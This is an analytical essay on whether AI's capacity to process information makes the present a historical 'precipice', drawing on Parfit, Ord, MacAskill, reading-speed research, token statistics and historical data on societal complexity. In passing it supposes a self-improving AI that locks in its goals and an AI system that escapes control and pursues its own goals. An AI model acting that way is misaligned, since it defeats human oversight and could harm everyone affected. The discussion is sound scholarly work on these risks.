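# Does AI's capacity to process information make the present a historical precipice?

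## What the claim says and what would count as a precipice

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then read, summarise, translate and write it. Together with related systems for images, sound and data, they have turned artificial intelligence (AI) into a general means of taking in information, combining it and acting on it. Some writers think this changes humanity's position. States, companies and electorates have always had to make choices with the limited amount of information that people can read, remember and discuss. If machines lift that limit, decisions made in the next few years or decades could have much larger consequences than earlier ones and might be much harder to undo, which would make the present a kind of precipice. Sceptics reply that people said much the same about the printing press, the telegraph and the internet.

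### The argument in four premises

In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the physicist Xiao-Liang Qi (2026) states the part of the claim about information. He argues that the main carrier of complex information on Earth has changed three times. DNA and RNA let living things store and copy useful traits. Language let people pass on experience without waiting for biological inheritance. Now AI systems interpret and combine information outside the human brain, which no earlier information technology did. Books and databases stored and delivered more than anyone could remember, but a person still had to make sense of it. Qi concedes that language models have not reached human-level general intelligence. He still calls the change "an unprecedented event in human history" because machines can now process complex, open-ended information with a breadth comparable to that of people in many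 domains. In his view, the most fundamental effect is that know-how, the practical judgement that apprentices used to acquire by working beside an expert, can now be copied.

Almost nothing in that account is about danger. Qi's subject is scientific research, and he is hopeful about it. Getting from there to a precipice takes several more steps, which are easier to inspect when someone writes them out:

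1. AI systems exceed the human capacity to process information.
2. Limited capacity used to constrain collective decisions, that is, the choices that a state, an electorate, a company or another institution makes for many people.
3. Removing the limit raises the stakes of those decisions.
4. This is happening now, faster than people can correct their errors.

The conclusion is that the present is a precipice.

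Premises 1 and 2 are claims of fact. Measurement could settle whether AI exceeds human capacity, once people agree on what to measure. To show that limited capacity used to constrain collective decisions, historians would have to show that governments failed to do certain things because they couldn't process enough information, not because they lacked money, soldiers or will. Premise 4 is also mostly factual, since it concerns dates and speeds, although calling an outcome an error requires a standard to judge it by.

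Premise 3 is the first to depend heavily on values. The stakes of a decision are the difference between the best and the worst outcome it could bring. Which outcomes are possible is a factual question, but how much better one is than another is a value judgment. Two people could agree on every fact about a permanent surveillance state and still disagree on whether it would be nearly as bad as human extinction. The factual part of premise 3 is not obvious either, because a government that sees the effects of its mistakes sooner might make fewer grave ones, so extra capacity could lower the stakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* allows for both higher and lower stakes. It forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and it recommends AI tools for collective decision-making to help prepare.

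Another version of the claim conflicts with premise 2. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) begins with the words "We stand at a precipice", but goes on to describe a problem of overload. AI multiplies the material and complexity that institutions have to handle, while the officials who ought to audit algorithms have no more attention to give than before. On this account, the old limit on collective decisions remains and has become more restrictive. The two views are compatible if the limit lifts for those who run the machines and tightens for those who have to check them. The danger would then come from the gap between those groups, whatever the total capacity.

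Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. High stakes and slow correction make a period dangerous, but mistakes that are corrected slowly are still corrected, whereas a fall from a precipice is irreversible. How serious this gap is depends on what "precipice" means.

### Sagan, Parfit and Ord on the period of danger

The idea that humanity is going through a dangerous period is older than language models. The astronomer Carl Sagan described it in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many worlds an intelligent species discovers science and soon gains the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they do with those means and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In this account, the danger begins when a species gains that power and ends only for those lucky and prudent enough to survive it.

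The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history", which gave the idea its other name. His reasons were the speed of scientific change and how much humanity stood to lose. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the greater moral difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater because, as The New York Review of Books explains, killing the last one percent would also destroy humanity's entire future. In a 2015 talk he added that there may be no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, in which case nobody else would create the civilisation that humanity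 had failed to create.

Parfit offered little argument that the critical time is now. William MacAskill (2020) observes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that Parfit, in his written work, simply asserted this while discussing other topics.

Parfit's student Toby Ord (2020) did argue for it at length in *The Precipice*, and the strong sense of "precipice" comes from him. Ord describes human history as a series of transitions that enlarged human power: the Agricultural, Scientific and Industrial Revolutions. Writing widened what he calls the "bandwidth between generations", but it falls within the agricultural era and does not count as a separate transition. The next transition came in July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb. From then on, the threats that humanity posed to itself exceeded those from nature. The Irish Times recounts that scientists had speculated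 about whether the test itself might ignite the atmosphere, and that James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought for an instant as he watched that it had.

Ord holds that such a period cannot last, because the risk accumulates. If, for illustration, the risk of final catastrophe were 10 percent in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 percent after ten centuries and half of one percent after fifty. (Ord's own guess for the present century is higher, about one in six.) He expects that within a small number of centuries humanity will either bring the risk down or fail to survive. This implies that the period will end, but not that the danger peaks today. Ord expects the risk to be higher next century if human wisdom does not catch up with human power.

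He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a failed world order that people could never escape. New dark ages would be terrible, but they do not qualify if people could one day emerge from them.

Ord explains the danger by arguing that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Information processing plays little part in this explanation, although missing information does. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders considered attacking Cuba without knowing that the Soviet Union had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons there for use against an invasion. The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, out of radio contact and under depth charges, did not know whether war had begun and ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. He stopped only because Vasili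 Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and refused to agree. Better information would have made the crisis safer. But these men were ignorant because of secrecy and radio silence, and processing the documents they had more quickly would not have revealed weapons that none of those documents mentioned.

### Extinction and lock-in

MacAskill distinguishes two views that could each support the belief that the present is decisive, which he calls the Time of Perils view and the Value Lock-In view.

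On the Time of Perils view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now. It has to be high compared with other periods, because if the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. And if the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has only a short future, so saving it from this year's danger gains much less than Parfit supposed. People must also be able to do something about the risk, because a certain and unavoidable asteroid collision would not make anyone's choices important.

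Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. On the Value Lock-In view, some technology will let the people or machines in charge at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates the view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who think this technology will be AI that is more intelligent than humans. In their scenario, such a system improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and may within days or weeks be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would determine what happens after that.

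Lock-in could turn out well. If wise values prevail, the moment is decisive but not catastrophic, so only the risk of a bad lock-in belongs to a precipice in Ord's sense. Lock-in could also happen too gradually for a society to say which year it occurred. Lahlou cites work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step until people can no longer recover their influence.

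Anyone arguing from AI's capacity to process information has to show how that capacity leads to one of these ends. It might speed up decisions about weapons until no one could stop them, which would raise the risk of extinction. It might also allow a government to watch everyone and respond to every sign of dissent, which would make lock-in more likely. Evidence for one of these paths is not evidence for the other.

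### Influentialness, and Mogensen's objection

Words like "critical" and "decisive" are vague, and MacAskill proposes a measure to replace them. The influentialness of a time is the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time, as opposed to investing it. The idea fits a model by Philip Trammell, who studies when philanthropists should give. With a little notation, the model comes to

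expected good at time *t* = *I*(*t*) × *u*(*x*)

where *x* is the amount a donor spends, *u* is a function that flattens as spending grows, and *I*(*t*) is a scale factor for the opportunities of the moment. That factor is influentialness. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, out of a truly astronomical number.

He chose the definition to help decide whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5 percent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Ignoring diminishing returns, giving now does as much good as waiting only if a dollar does about 17,000 times as much good today as a dollar of the same real value would in 200 years. That ratio falls to about seven if we measure the fund as a share of the world economy and its rate of return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point.

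How influential a time is depends partly on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of finding this out. He calls that time "pivotal" but not particularly influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have used resources to do much expected good. If AI helps people foresee the results of their choices, it could therefore make a pivotal time influential without changing the level of danger. It could also make later times more influential than the present. In MacAskill's example, someone has a 60 percent chance of making a decision correctly, and a successor would have an 80 percent chance. If a correct decision is worth 1 unit and a wrong one nothing, it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to leave the decision to the successor. The prospect of better tools is thus a reason to delay a decision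 when delay is possible. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is unlikely, based on base rates and the trend of past centuries.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim changes the subject by leaving out the worry about extinction that motivated Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that there will be an astronomical number of people, and holds that those alive today are among the most influential of them. Anyone who knew this to be true would also know that humanity was not about to die out, and would have no reason to treat the risk of extinction this century as urgent. For Parfit, the hinge of history is the time when that risk is most urgent.

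Mogensen suggests repairing the claim to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, whatever the actual number turns out to be. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last can accept this without contradiction, since a 90 percent chance of a trillion trillion descendants still makes the expected number enormous. The change also affects how probable the claim is at the outset. It seems a fair correction. It changes MacAskill's hinge claim but not influentialness itself, because one can ask how much good a unit of resources would do in 2026 without assuming anything about how many people will live after that.

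Mogensen finds several problems with influentialness too, one of which concerns the hunter-gatherer. MacAskill says that the probabilities in "expected good" are the ones people assign today. By those probabilities, the hunter-gatherer *could* have done a great deal of good, and his ignorance only made it less likely that he would. We can keep the contrast with a merely pivotal time by asking instead how much good he would have done had he tried, using his beliefs to predict his choice and present-day beliefs to value the result.

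A donor deciding whether to wait should consider how much more good spending does than investing, but Mogensen thinks MacAskill's reasoning relies on the rise in the effectiveness of direct spending. Suppose that in 1600 one unit of resources did 1 unit of good whether its owner spent or invested it, and that today it does 10 either way. Direct spending has become ten times as effective, but its advantage over investing is zero in both years.

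Influentialness is therefore a useful but partial test for a precipice. It measures whether people now have an unusual chance to do good, which they might have even in a perfectly safe century if there were an easy way to improve the long-run future.

### The historians' weaker notion

Historians and social scientists have a more modest concept, the critical juncture, which is a large, rapid and discontinuous change that leaves a long legacy. Seymour Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea to the social sciences in 1967. They argued that upheavals such as the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution forced settlements of conflicts between church and state or between owners and workers, and that these settlements then "froze" for long periods. Arthur Stinchcombe explained in 1968 that a legacy can outlive its origin because the cause that creates an institution may differ from the cause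 that keeps it going. For example, a war leads a king to set up a tax office, the taxes pay the officials, and the officials defend the tax long after the war is over.

That resembles lock-in, but the legacy of a critical juncture is stable for a long time rather than for ever, and Rokkan expected later junctures to modify it. Critical junctures are also fairly common. Scholars have applied the term to the French and Russian Revolutions, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Kathleen Thelen and others doubt that abrupt changes deserve so much attention, and emphasise slow, cumulative change.

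A critical juncture is therefore a turning point, a period of large and lasting change that need not be irreversible or put humanity's future at risk. If writers on AI mean only this, their claim is fairly modest and gives no reason to treat the present as more urgent than 1789.

### Four conditions, and the case of print

The strong claim is harder to satisfy. For the present to be a precipice because of AI's capacity to process information, four conditions have to hold:

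1. The stakes are higher than before and after.
2. The outcome is hard to reverse.
3. Present choices matter.
4. Information processing is the cause.

People tend to forget that the condition on stakes also compares the present with what comes after. If stakes rise steadily, every year has the highest stakes so far, but no year is a precipice. "Hard to reverse" has to mean practically permanent, which fits Ord's exclusion of dark ages from which people recover. Choices matter only if somebody can change the outcome and has some idea how. MacAskill notes that opportunities to protect the long-run future mean little to a rural farmer in the Central African Republic who has no access to them, so it matters whose choices are at issue.

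One way to test the condition on cause is to hold information processing at the level of, say, 2010 and ask how much of the danger remains. The danger from nuclear weapons would remain in full. By Ord's account, the period since 1945 has high stakes, a permanent downside and room for choice, and it would have had them even if nobody had built a language model. Evidence about nuclear arsenals may well support the view that the present is a precipice, but it doesn't support the claim that information processing makes it one. The same caution applies to an AI system that escapes control and pursues its own goals. Such a system processes information, but the four premises are about what happens to the decisions that institutions make for people, so a disaster that bypassed those decisions would need a different argument.

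The spread of print in Europe after Johannes Gutenberg's press of the 1450s was clearly a turning point. Printers could produce in a week what had taken scribes years, and print helped spread the Reformation, which is one of Lipset and Rokkan's own examples. Print also meets the test of cause reasonably well if copying and distribution count as processing, though Qi would object that readers still did all the interpreting. Choices mattered to some extent, since princes and city councils decided which presses to license and which church to support. But they could hardly foresee or affect the very long run. MacAskill points out that a well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most of the existential risks of the time, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about them.

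Print does not meet the conditions of stakes and permanence. The wars of religion were dreadful, but they did not endanger the survival of the species, and the stakes of human decisions were higher in 1962 than at any time in the sixteenth century. The permanence condition applies to the outcome of a technology. Print itself was very hard to reverse, but later generations remained free to revise its outcome, and states that had enforced a single confession came to tolerate several. The best counterargument is that religious institutions can carry values across many centuries, which Mogensen records as an exception that MacAskill allows to his low estimate of what people could achieve in 1600. But values can last for centuries without becoming impossible to change.

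Evidence that a change is large, fast and without precedent is good evidence of a turning point, which is the weak sense of the claim. It does not justify calling the period a precipice in the strong sense, with the urgency that Ord attached to the risk of losing everything. People have long confused the two. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The unification that followed was a turning point, but the dynasty that carried it out fell within about fifteen years. With AI, the confusion usually starts with the word "unprecedented". If Qi is right about all three of his transformations, AI's capacity to process information is greater than anything before it. That leaves open whether the stakes will be higher still a century from now, and whether people could undo a bad decision made with AI's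 help.

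## Measure how much more information AI systems process than people

Whether AI systems exceed the human capacity to process information, as stated in premise 1, depends on what "process" means. Suppose a ministry asks the public about a plan for a new reservoir and receives a million replies. Processing them involves reading them (volume), noticing that the blocked culvert a farmer mentions in one reply explains the flood a shopkeeper complains of in another (combination), and deciding whether the plan should change (judgement). A person or machine can be excellent at one of these and poor at another, so each needs its own measure. Volume can be measured in words per hour, combination by correct answers to questions that depend on facts far apart in the text, and judgement by whether conclusions hold up.

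### How fast people read

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long given 300 as the normal speed, partly because early researchers used short, easy passages.

Training doesn't increase reading speed much, because the eye limits it. The eye stops about four times a second and takes in seven or eight letters at each stop, which comes to 280 words a minute by one rough estimate that Brysbaert quotes. He also cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

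People slow down further when they have to catch mistakes. Brysbaert describes several old tests in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that did not fit. Students read about 309 words a minute on the easiest test and 212 on one with college-level paragraphs. On another difficult test, they read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The harder tests also lasted longer, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reading speed is hard to interpret without knowing how much the reader had to understand.

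### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, asked how much information actually makes a difference to what a person does. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate

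2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Very different activities give roughly the same figure. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded first inspects the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second. A record holder memorised binary digits for five minutes at 4.9 bits a second. Reading gives a higher rate, 28 to 45 bits a second, but that range assumes fast readers. The typist's formula gives about 20 bits a second for Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed.

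The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing and dreaming because even defining a rate for them would be hard. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that they had also left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would make the rate "vastly higher". He found their argument convincing for conscious tasks.

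The cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses, and they have no explanation for most of that gap. Because the 10 bits a second used in behaviour are what remains after a person has discarded nearly everything else, that figure doesn't measure how much people take in.

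### What the token counts measure

Companies publish far larger numbers for machines, counted in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reports Google's claim that it now processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. If all of this were English text, everyone on Earth would have to read for about 41 minutes a day to keep up, compared with eight seconds a day two years earlier.

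Part of the traffic comes from software developers' programs, which call Google's models directly. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) puts this part at about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the total. The rate had reached 32 billion by the company's third-quarter earnings call, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. That is about as much as 100 million people would read in a minute.

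These are a company's own figures, which its chief executive announced to developers and investors. A total of tokens processed also counts the same document again each time a model rereads it.

The comparison with people varies enormously depending on which human rate is used. At one bit per character, Google's monthly total is about 4.6 billion bits a second. That equals the behavioural output of 460 million people at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second each, or the intake of the cone cells in three eyes. Both calculations are correct, but only the second compares intake with intake, and most of what an eye takes in is not text. For documents, the fair comparison is between the tokens AI systems read and the words people read, and on that measure AI systems are far ahead of any person or institution.

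### A million public comments

Governments have begun to use AI to read replies to public consultations, and the ministry's million replies illustrate its advantage over human readers. If each reply has 200 words, there are 200 million words to read. One person reading 238 words a minute would need 14,000 hours, or seven years at 2,000 hours a year. Across the usual range of reading speeds, it would take between five and a half and nine and a half years. Students who had to spot a misplaced word read 154 words a minute, and at that speed it would take almost eleven years.

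The consultation's 200 million words are about 267 million tokens. If a provider charges $2 per million input tokens, having a model read all of them costs about $530. Prices differ greatly between models, and the total would be $53 at 20 cents per million tokens and just under $2,700 at $10. Clerks paid $30 an hour would cost $420,000.

The $530 covers reading and nothing else. If the model takes the replies one at a time, it also has to read its instructions a million times over. It has to write something about each reply, and providers usually charge several times more for text that a model writes than for text it reads. Somebody should also check a sample of the results. With some plausible assumptions, the bill looks like this:

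| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the replies | 267 million tokens at $2 per million | $533 |
| Reading the instructions | 400 tokens with each reply, at $2 per million | $800 |
| Writing a 50-word note on each reply | 67 million tokens at $10 per million | $667 |
| Checking 1,000 replies by hand | 14 hours at $30 an hour | $420 |
| Total | | $2,420 |

The full job costs more than four times as much as the reading, though it is still very cheap. AI's advantage is also less absolute than "seven years" suggests, because a hundred clerks could read everything in three and a half weeks, or in two days if nine in ten replies were copies of one campaign letter. Institutions with money could always pay to have this much text processed, but now it costs them only a few thousand dollars.

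The harm from errors is harder to estimate. If the checker finds that the model misread 20 of the 1,000 replies in a random sample, the true error rate is probably between 1.1 and 2.9 percent, which means the model misread between 11,000 and 29,000 of the million replies. That may be tolerable if the ministry only wants to know how many people object to the reservoir. The errors matter more if ten of the replies come from engineers who have each noticed the same flaw in the dam. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including even one of the ten, so the model could miss all of them and the check would almost certainly not reveal it. Somebody would have to read every reply to be sure of finding them, which would take the full 14,000 hours.

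### Combining facts that lie far apart

A model that handles replies one at a time can't connect the farmer's culvert with the shopkeeper's flood. It must read both replies together, and every model has a context length, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. If that maximum is one million, the consultation must be split into 267 batches of about 3,750 replies each.

A million replies form about 500 billion pairs, any of which might contain a connection like the one between the culvert and the flood. Only one pair in 267, or 0.4 percent, falls within a single batch. If a hundred clerks read 10,000 replies each, the same clerk would read both replies in 1 percent of the pairs. But no clerk remembers 10,000 replies, while a model has its whole batch available when it answers.

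One way round the limit is for the model to write notes on every batch and then read all the notes together. This works for themes that many people raise, but the model may leave the culvert out of its notes because nothing yet shows that it matters. Alternatively, an official can have the model search all the replies for mentions of culverts, but only if the official has already thought of them.

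A long context doesn't prove that a model can combine information either, because context length only measures how much text fits in. In the simplest test, the model has to find one odd sentence hidden in a long document, which measures search. To test combination, researchers have to place two facts far apart, word them so that the model can't connect them by matching words, and ask a question that needs both. They should then ask the same question with the two facts side by side on one page. If the model answers correctly from the page but fails with the long document, the length caused the failure. People should take the test too, because they also lose track of what they read 300 pages ago.

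Qi makes the strongest claim for machines here, that they can now interpret and combine information themselves, whereas earlier computers could only carry out procedures that somebody had spelled out. A hospital computer in 1995 could match patients with their prescriptions because a programmer had specified which columns to compare. Nobody could have written such a procedure for the farmer and the shopkeeper, who used different words, described different events and did not know that they had anything to do with each other. A language model can at least attempt the connection without one. But Qi argues from the breadth of what models can do. That doesn't show how many of the connections in a ministry's 500 billion pairs a model would find, or how many false ones it would produce.

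### Judgement

Qi mentions synthesis and judgement together, but a model could easily do the first well and the second badly. For instance, it could correctly connect the culvert with the flood and still advise the ministry to abandon the reservoir, when clearing the culvert would have been enough.

Judgement is also the hardest of the three to measure. Every task that Zheng and Meister use has some criterion for a correct solution, such as a solved cube or the right order of cards, and without one they could not separate signal from noise. In mathematics and programming, a proof or a working program shows whether a machine was right. A consultation on a reservoir has no criterion of this kind. Experienced officials could read the same replies and compare summaries without knowing who wrote which, counting statements that the replies do not support and important points left out. That would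 test whether the summaries are accurate, but it might take years to find out whether the decision was sound, and people would still disagree about how to weigh a farm against a town's water supply.

Qi proposes that AI will have become a research collaborator, rather than merely a tool, when its contribution to a project is comparable to a graduate student's. He writes that AI "may eventually" cross this threshold, and he sees early cases of it making useful suggestions and unexpected connections. For now he recommends giving it routine work, such as reviewing literature and cleaning data, so that researchers have more time for judgement and interpretation. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that although Qi calls machine information processing unprecedented, he does not claim that machines already judge better than people.

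People often mistake how much an AI system reads for how much it understands. A model can read every reply and still misjudge what the public thinks, and a system that reads as much as 100 million people isn't necessarily wiser than any committee. When the psychologist Ronald Carver presented passages to people at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, they understood a smaller part of each passage as the speed rose. By Brysbaert's account, the amount they understood per minute peaked at around 300 words a minute, then fell. Models have no such peak at human speeds, but their reading and understanding still need separate tests.

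### Machines passed people in volume long ago

If premise 1 is only about volume, an obvious objection is that it has been true for decades. Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years would get through about 2.5 billion words, or some 31,000 books of ordinary length. Large libraries held more than that long before electronic computers existed.

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated how much information the world could store, communicate and compute between 1986 and 2007, using an inventory of 60 technologies that ranged from newsprint and vinyl records to mobile phones and supercomputers. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) reports that general-purpose computing grew by 58 percent a year in that period, two-way telecommunication by 28 percent, storage by 23 percent and broadcasting by 6 percent. *How to Measure the World's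 Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), a companion article with slightly revised figures, puts storage at 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007, where an exabyte is a billion billion bytes. Computing capacity of all kinds grew about 270,000-fold, while Hilbert and López assume that human capacity stayed roughly constant.

Much of this activity already took place without people directing it. General-purpose computers, the kind that people direct themselves, had 41 percent of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3 percent by 2007, when the rest was in specialised chips inside other machines. Hilbert and López conclude that by then computers could process more information among themselves than people could process with them. Most of the specialised capacity was in graphics chips, which put pictures on screens, so it would be odd to treat it as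 a rival to human thought.

Their figures are also easily retold as if people understood all the information they received. Broadcasting in 2007 delivered the equivalent of 174 newspapers a day to every person on Earth. USC's press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), described this as the equivalent of everyone "reading 174 newspapers every day", although nobody read that much. Television accounted for well over 90 percent of all the information communicated, and the same total corresponds to every set in the world running for almost three hours a day. Zheng and Meister say that a viewer of a streamed film never extracts more than 10 bits a second, however fast the connection.

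Google's token count has grown much faster than anything in the inventory, by a factor of about 330 in two years. At 58 percent a year, the same growth would have taken more than twelve years. But this is one company's count for a young product that started from almost nothing, while Hilbert and López measured the whole world's equipment. Fast growth from a small base is common in new technologies, and it does not mean that machines have only recently begun to process information in large volumes.

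Machines can now combine facts from ordinary language without anyone first specifying how. This ability is the most interesting part of Premise 1 and the hardest to quantify. The premise's defenders can fairly say that no library, database or television network could have connected the farmer with the shopkeeper. But to show how reliably a model can make such connections across a million replies, they need to test how well it combines facts. The quadrillions of tokens can't replace those tests, because they measure the one respect in which machines were already far ahead in 2007.

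## Check whether information processing was what limited collective decisions

Premise 2 is that limited capacity to process information used to constrain collective decisions. Even if language models pass every test of combining facts, they will change what governments and electorates do only where this was true. If the minister decided to build the reservoir before the consultation opened, the decision is the same whether a model, a hundred clerks or nobody reads the million replies.

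### Why capacity might have been the limit

The case for premise 2 starts with individuals. In the 1950s the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon described human rationality as "bounded". People can't examine every option and all its consequences, so they search until they find one that is good enough. Simon later pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention becomes scarcer as information becomes more plentiful. An official who receives ten good reports and has time for two is no better informed than a colleague who receives only those two. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains that economists who study organisations assume that, because attention is scarce, many people have to share the work of deciding.

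The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith argued in the 1970s that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to exchange to carry it out. Rules and plans cover routine cases, and staff refer exceptions upwards. When there are more exceptions than senior managers can handle, the organisation can add capacity, for instance by buying computers or letting departments deal with each other directly. It can also reduce the information it needs by keeping spare stock, allowing more time or splitting into self-contained units. For example, an army that can't predict which garrison will run short of grain can fill every granary, which is wasteful but keeps the soldiers fed. A shortage of capacity may therefore only make a task slower or more expensive, whereas premise 2 is most interesting if there were things institutions could not do even with all the resources they had.

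The archaeologist Gregory Johnson applied similar reasoning to early societies. In 1982 he coined the term "scalar stress" for the trouble groups have making decisions and settling quarrels as they grow. A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might have to agree, so 6 people form 15 pairs and 150 people form 11,175. On this account, hierarchy reduces the communication needed by reducing the number of pairs. If the 150 people live in 25 households and decide through the heads of household, the heads form only 300 pairs. If the heads then divide into five groups of five, and each group chooses a speaker, there are 10 pairs in each group and 10 among the speakers, or 60 in total.

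If Simon, Galbraith and Johnson are right, and if hierarchy can only do so much to reduce the information each person has to process, societies should have found it hard to grow beyond a certain size until they had better ways to record and pass on information.

### Size first, then writing and money

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for this pattern in Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological knowledge about past societies, coded century by century. They used 285 polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) in 30 regions, dating from the Neolithic until just before each region industrialised. An earlier team had condensed 51 variables into nine scores. Four measure scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other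 five cover government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text and money.

A polity that scores high on one of the nine measures usually scores high on the rest. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, a single axis of general complexity accounts for 77 percent of the variation. Shin and colleagues examined the second axis, which accounts for another 6 percent. A polity moves down this axis when its territory and population grow faster than its writing, texts and money, and up when they grow more slowly. The researchers averaged scores on the second axis over polities of similar general complexity and plotted the result.

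The line falls, rises and falls again, whereas it would be flat if size and information processing had grown in step. Small societies mostly just get bigger until they reach what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold. After that, writing, texts and money develop faster than size. Beyond a second bend, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. Upper Egypt around 3600 BC and Iceland around AD 1000 lie near the first threshold, and Upper Egypt around 2100 BC lies near the second. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the Information Threshold in AD 400 and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a script modelled on Chinese and a formal law code. Between 400 and 600, its dominant clan greatly extended the area it controlled.

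Shin and colleagues infer that limited systems for writing and exchange may hold back a polity's growth, and that better systems allow growth to resume. They find no small societies with sophisticated information processing. They also wonder whether some unexplained collapses happened because a polity outgrew its record-keeping, though they think the Seshat database is too small to show this.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Shin and colleagues found the thresholds by looking at the graphs. Their sample has only six regions in the Americas and omits the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. They warn that the most complex polities may look alike only because they have reached the top of the scales that Seshat's designers chose for pre-modern societies.

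Limits on the scores could also explain the bends. A village without writing can't score any lower for writing, so at first only its size can change. At the other end, Seshat's scale for money stops at paper currency, and a state with every listed kind of text can't score any higher for texts, though its population can keep growing. The line would then bend twice even if a low capacity to process information never held any society back.

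The order of events also doesn't show what caused what. Large states may have adopted writing because they could afford scribes. Shin and colleagues themselves suspect that transport was the original obstacle in the Americas. Few societies there had animals that could carry people or heavy loads, so few grew large enough to need writing.

### Farming, iron and cavalry

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the causes of growth from the things that merely accompany it. They used a larger release of Seshat, with 373 societies in 35 regions. They reasoned that a factor that drives complexity should help predict a society's complexity a century later, beyond what its present complexity already predicts. They tried 17 factors in more than 100,000 combinations and chose the models that fitted best after a penalty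 for each extra term. They did this separately for a polity's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the specialisation of its government.

In the analysis, agriculture and warfare were the main drivers of size and hierarchy. Both increased with the productivity of farming and with the time since a region had adopted it. Military technology mattered too, and the spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor. In the equation for size, the arrival of both adds 0.32 to the next century's score. One point on that scale is a tenfold difference, so a polity becomes about twice as large as it would otherwise have been (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1), and the effect builds up over later centuries. In each major part of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did, and the biggest covered more than three million square kilometres.

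Writing and texts represented the theory that governments developed because someone had to manage the flow of information. They were in two of the three best models, but their effects were too weak to distinguish from chance. Money was in none of the three, and neither was population, which represented Johnson's scalar stress in the models for hierarchy and government. When Turchin and colleagues replaced warfare with factors such as public works, trade and information, the fit worsened by 23 to 63 points on a measure where a gap of ten leaves the weaker model with essentially no support.

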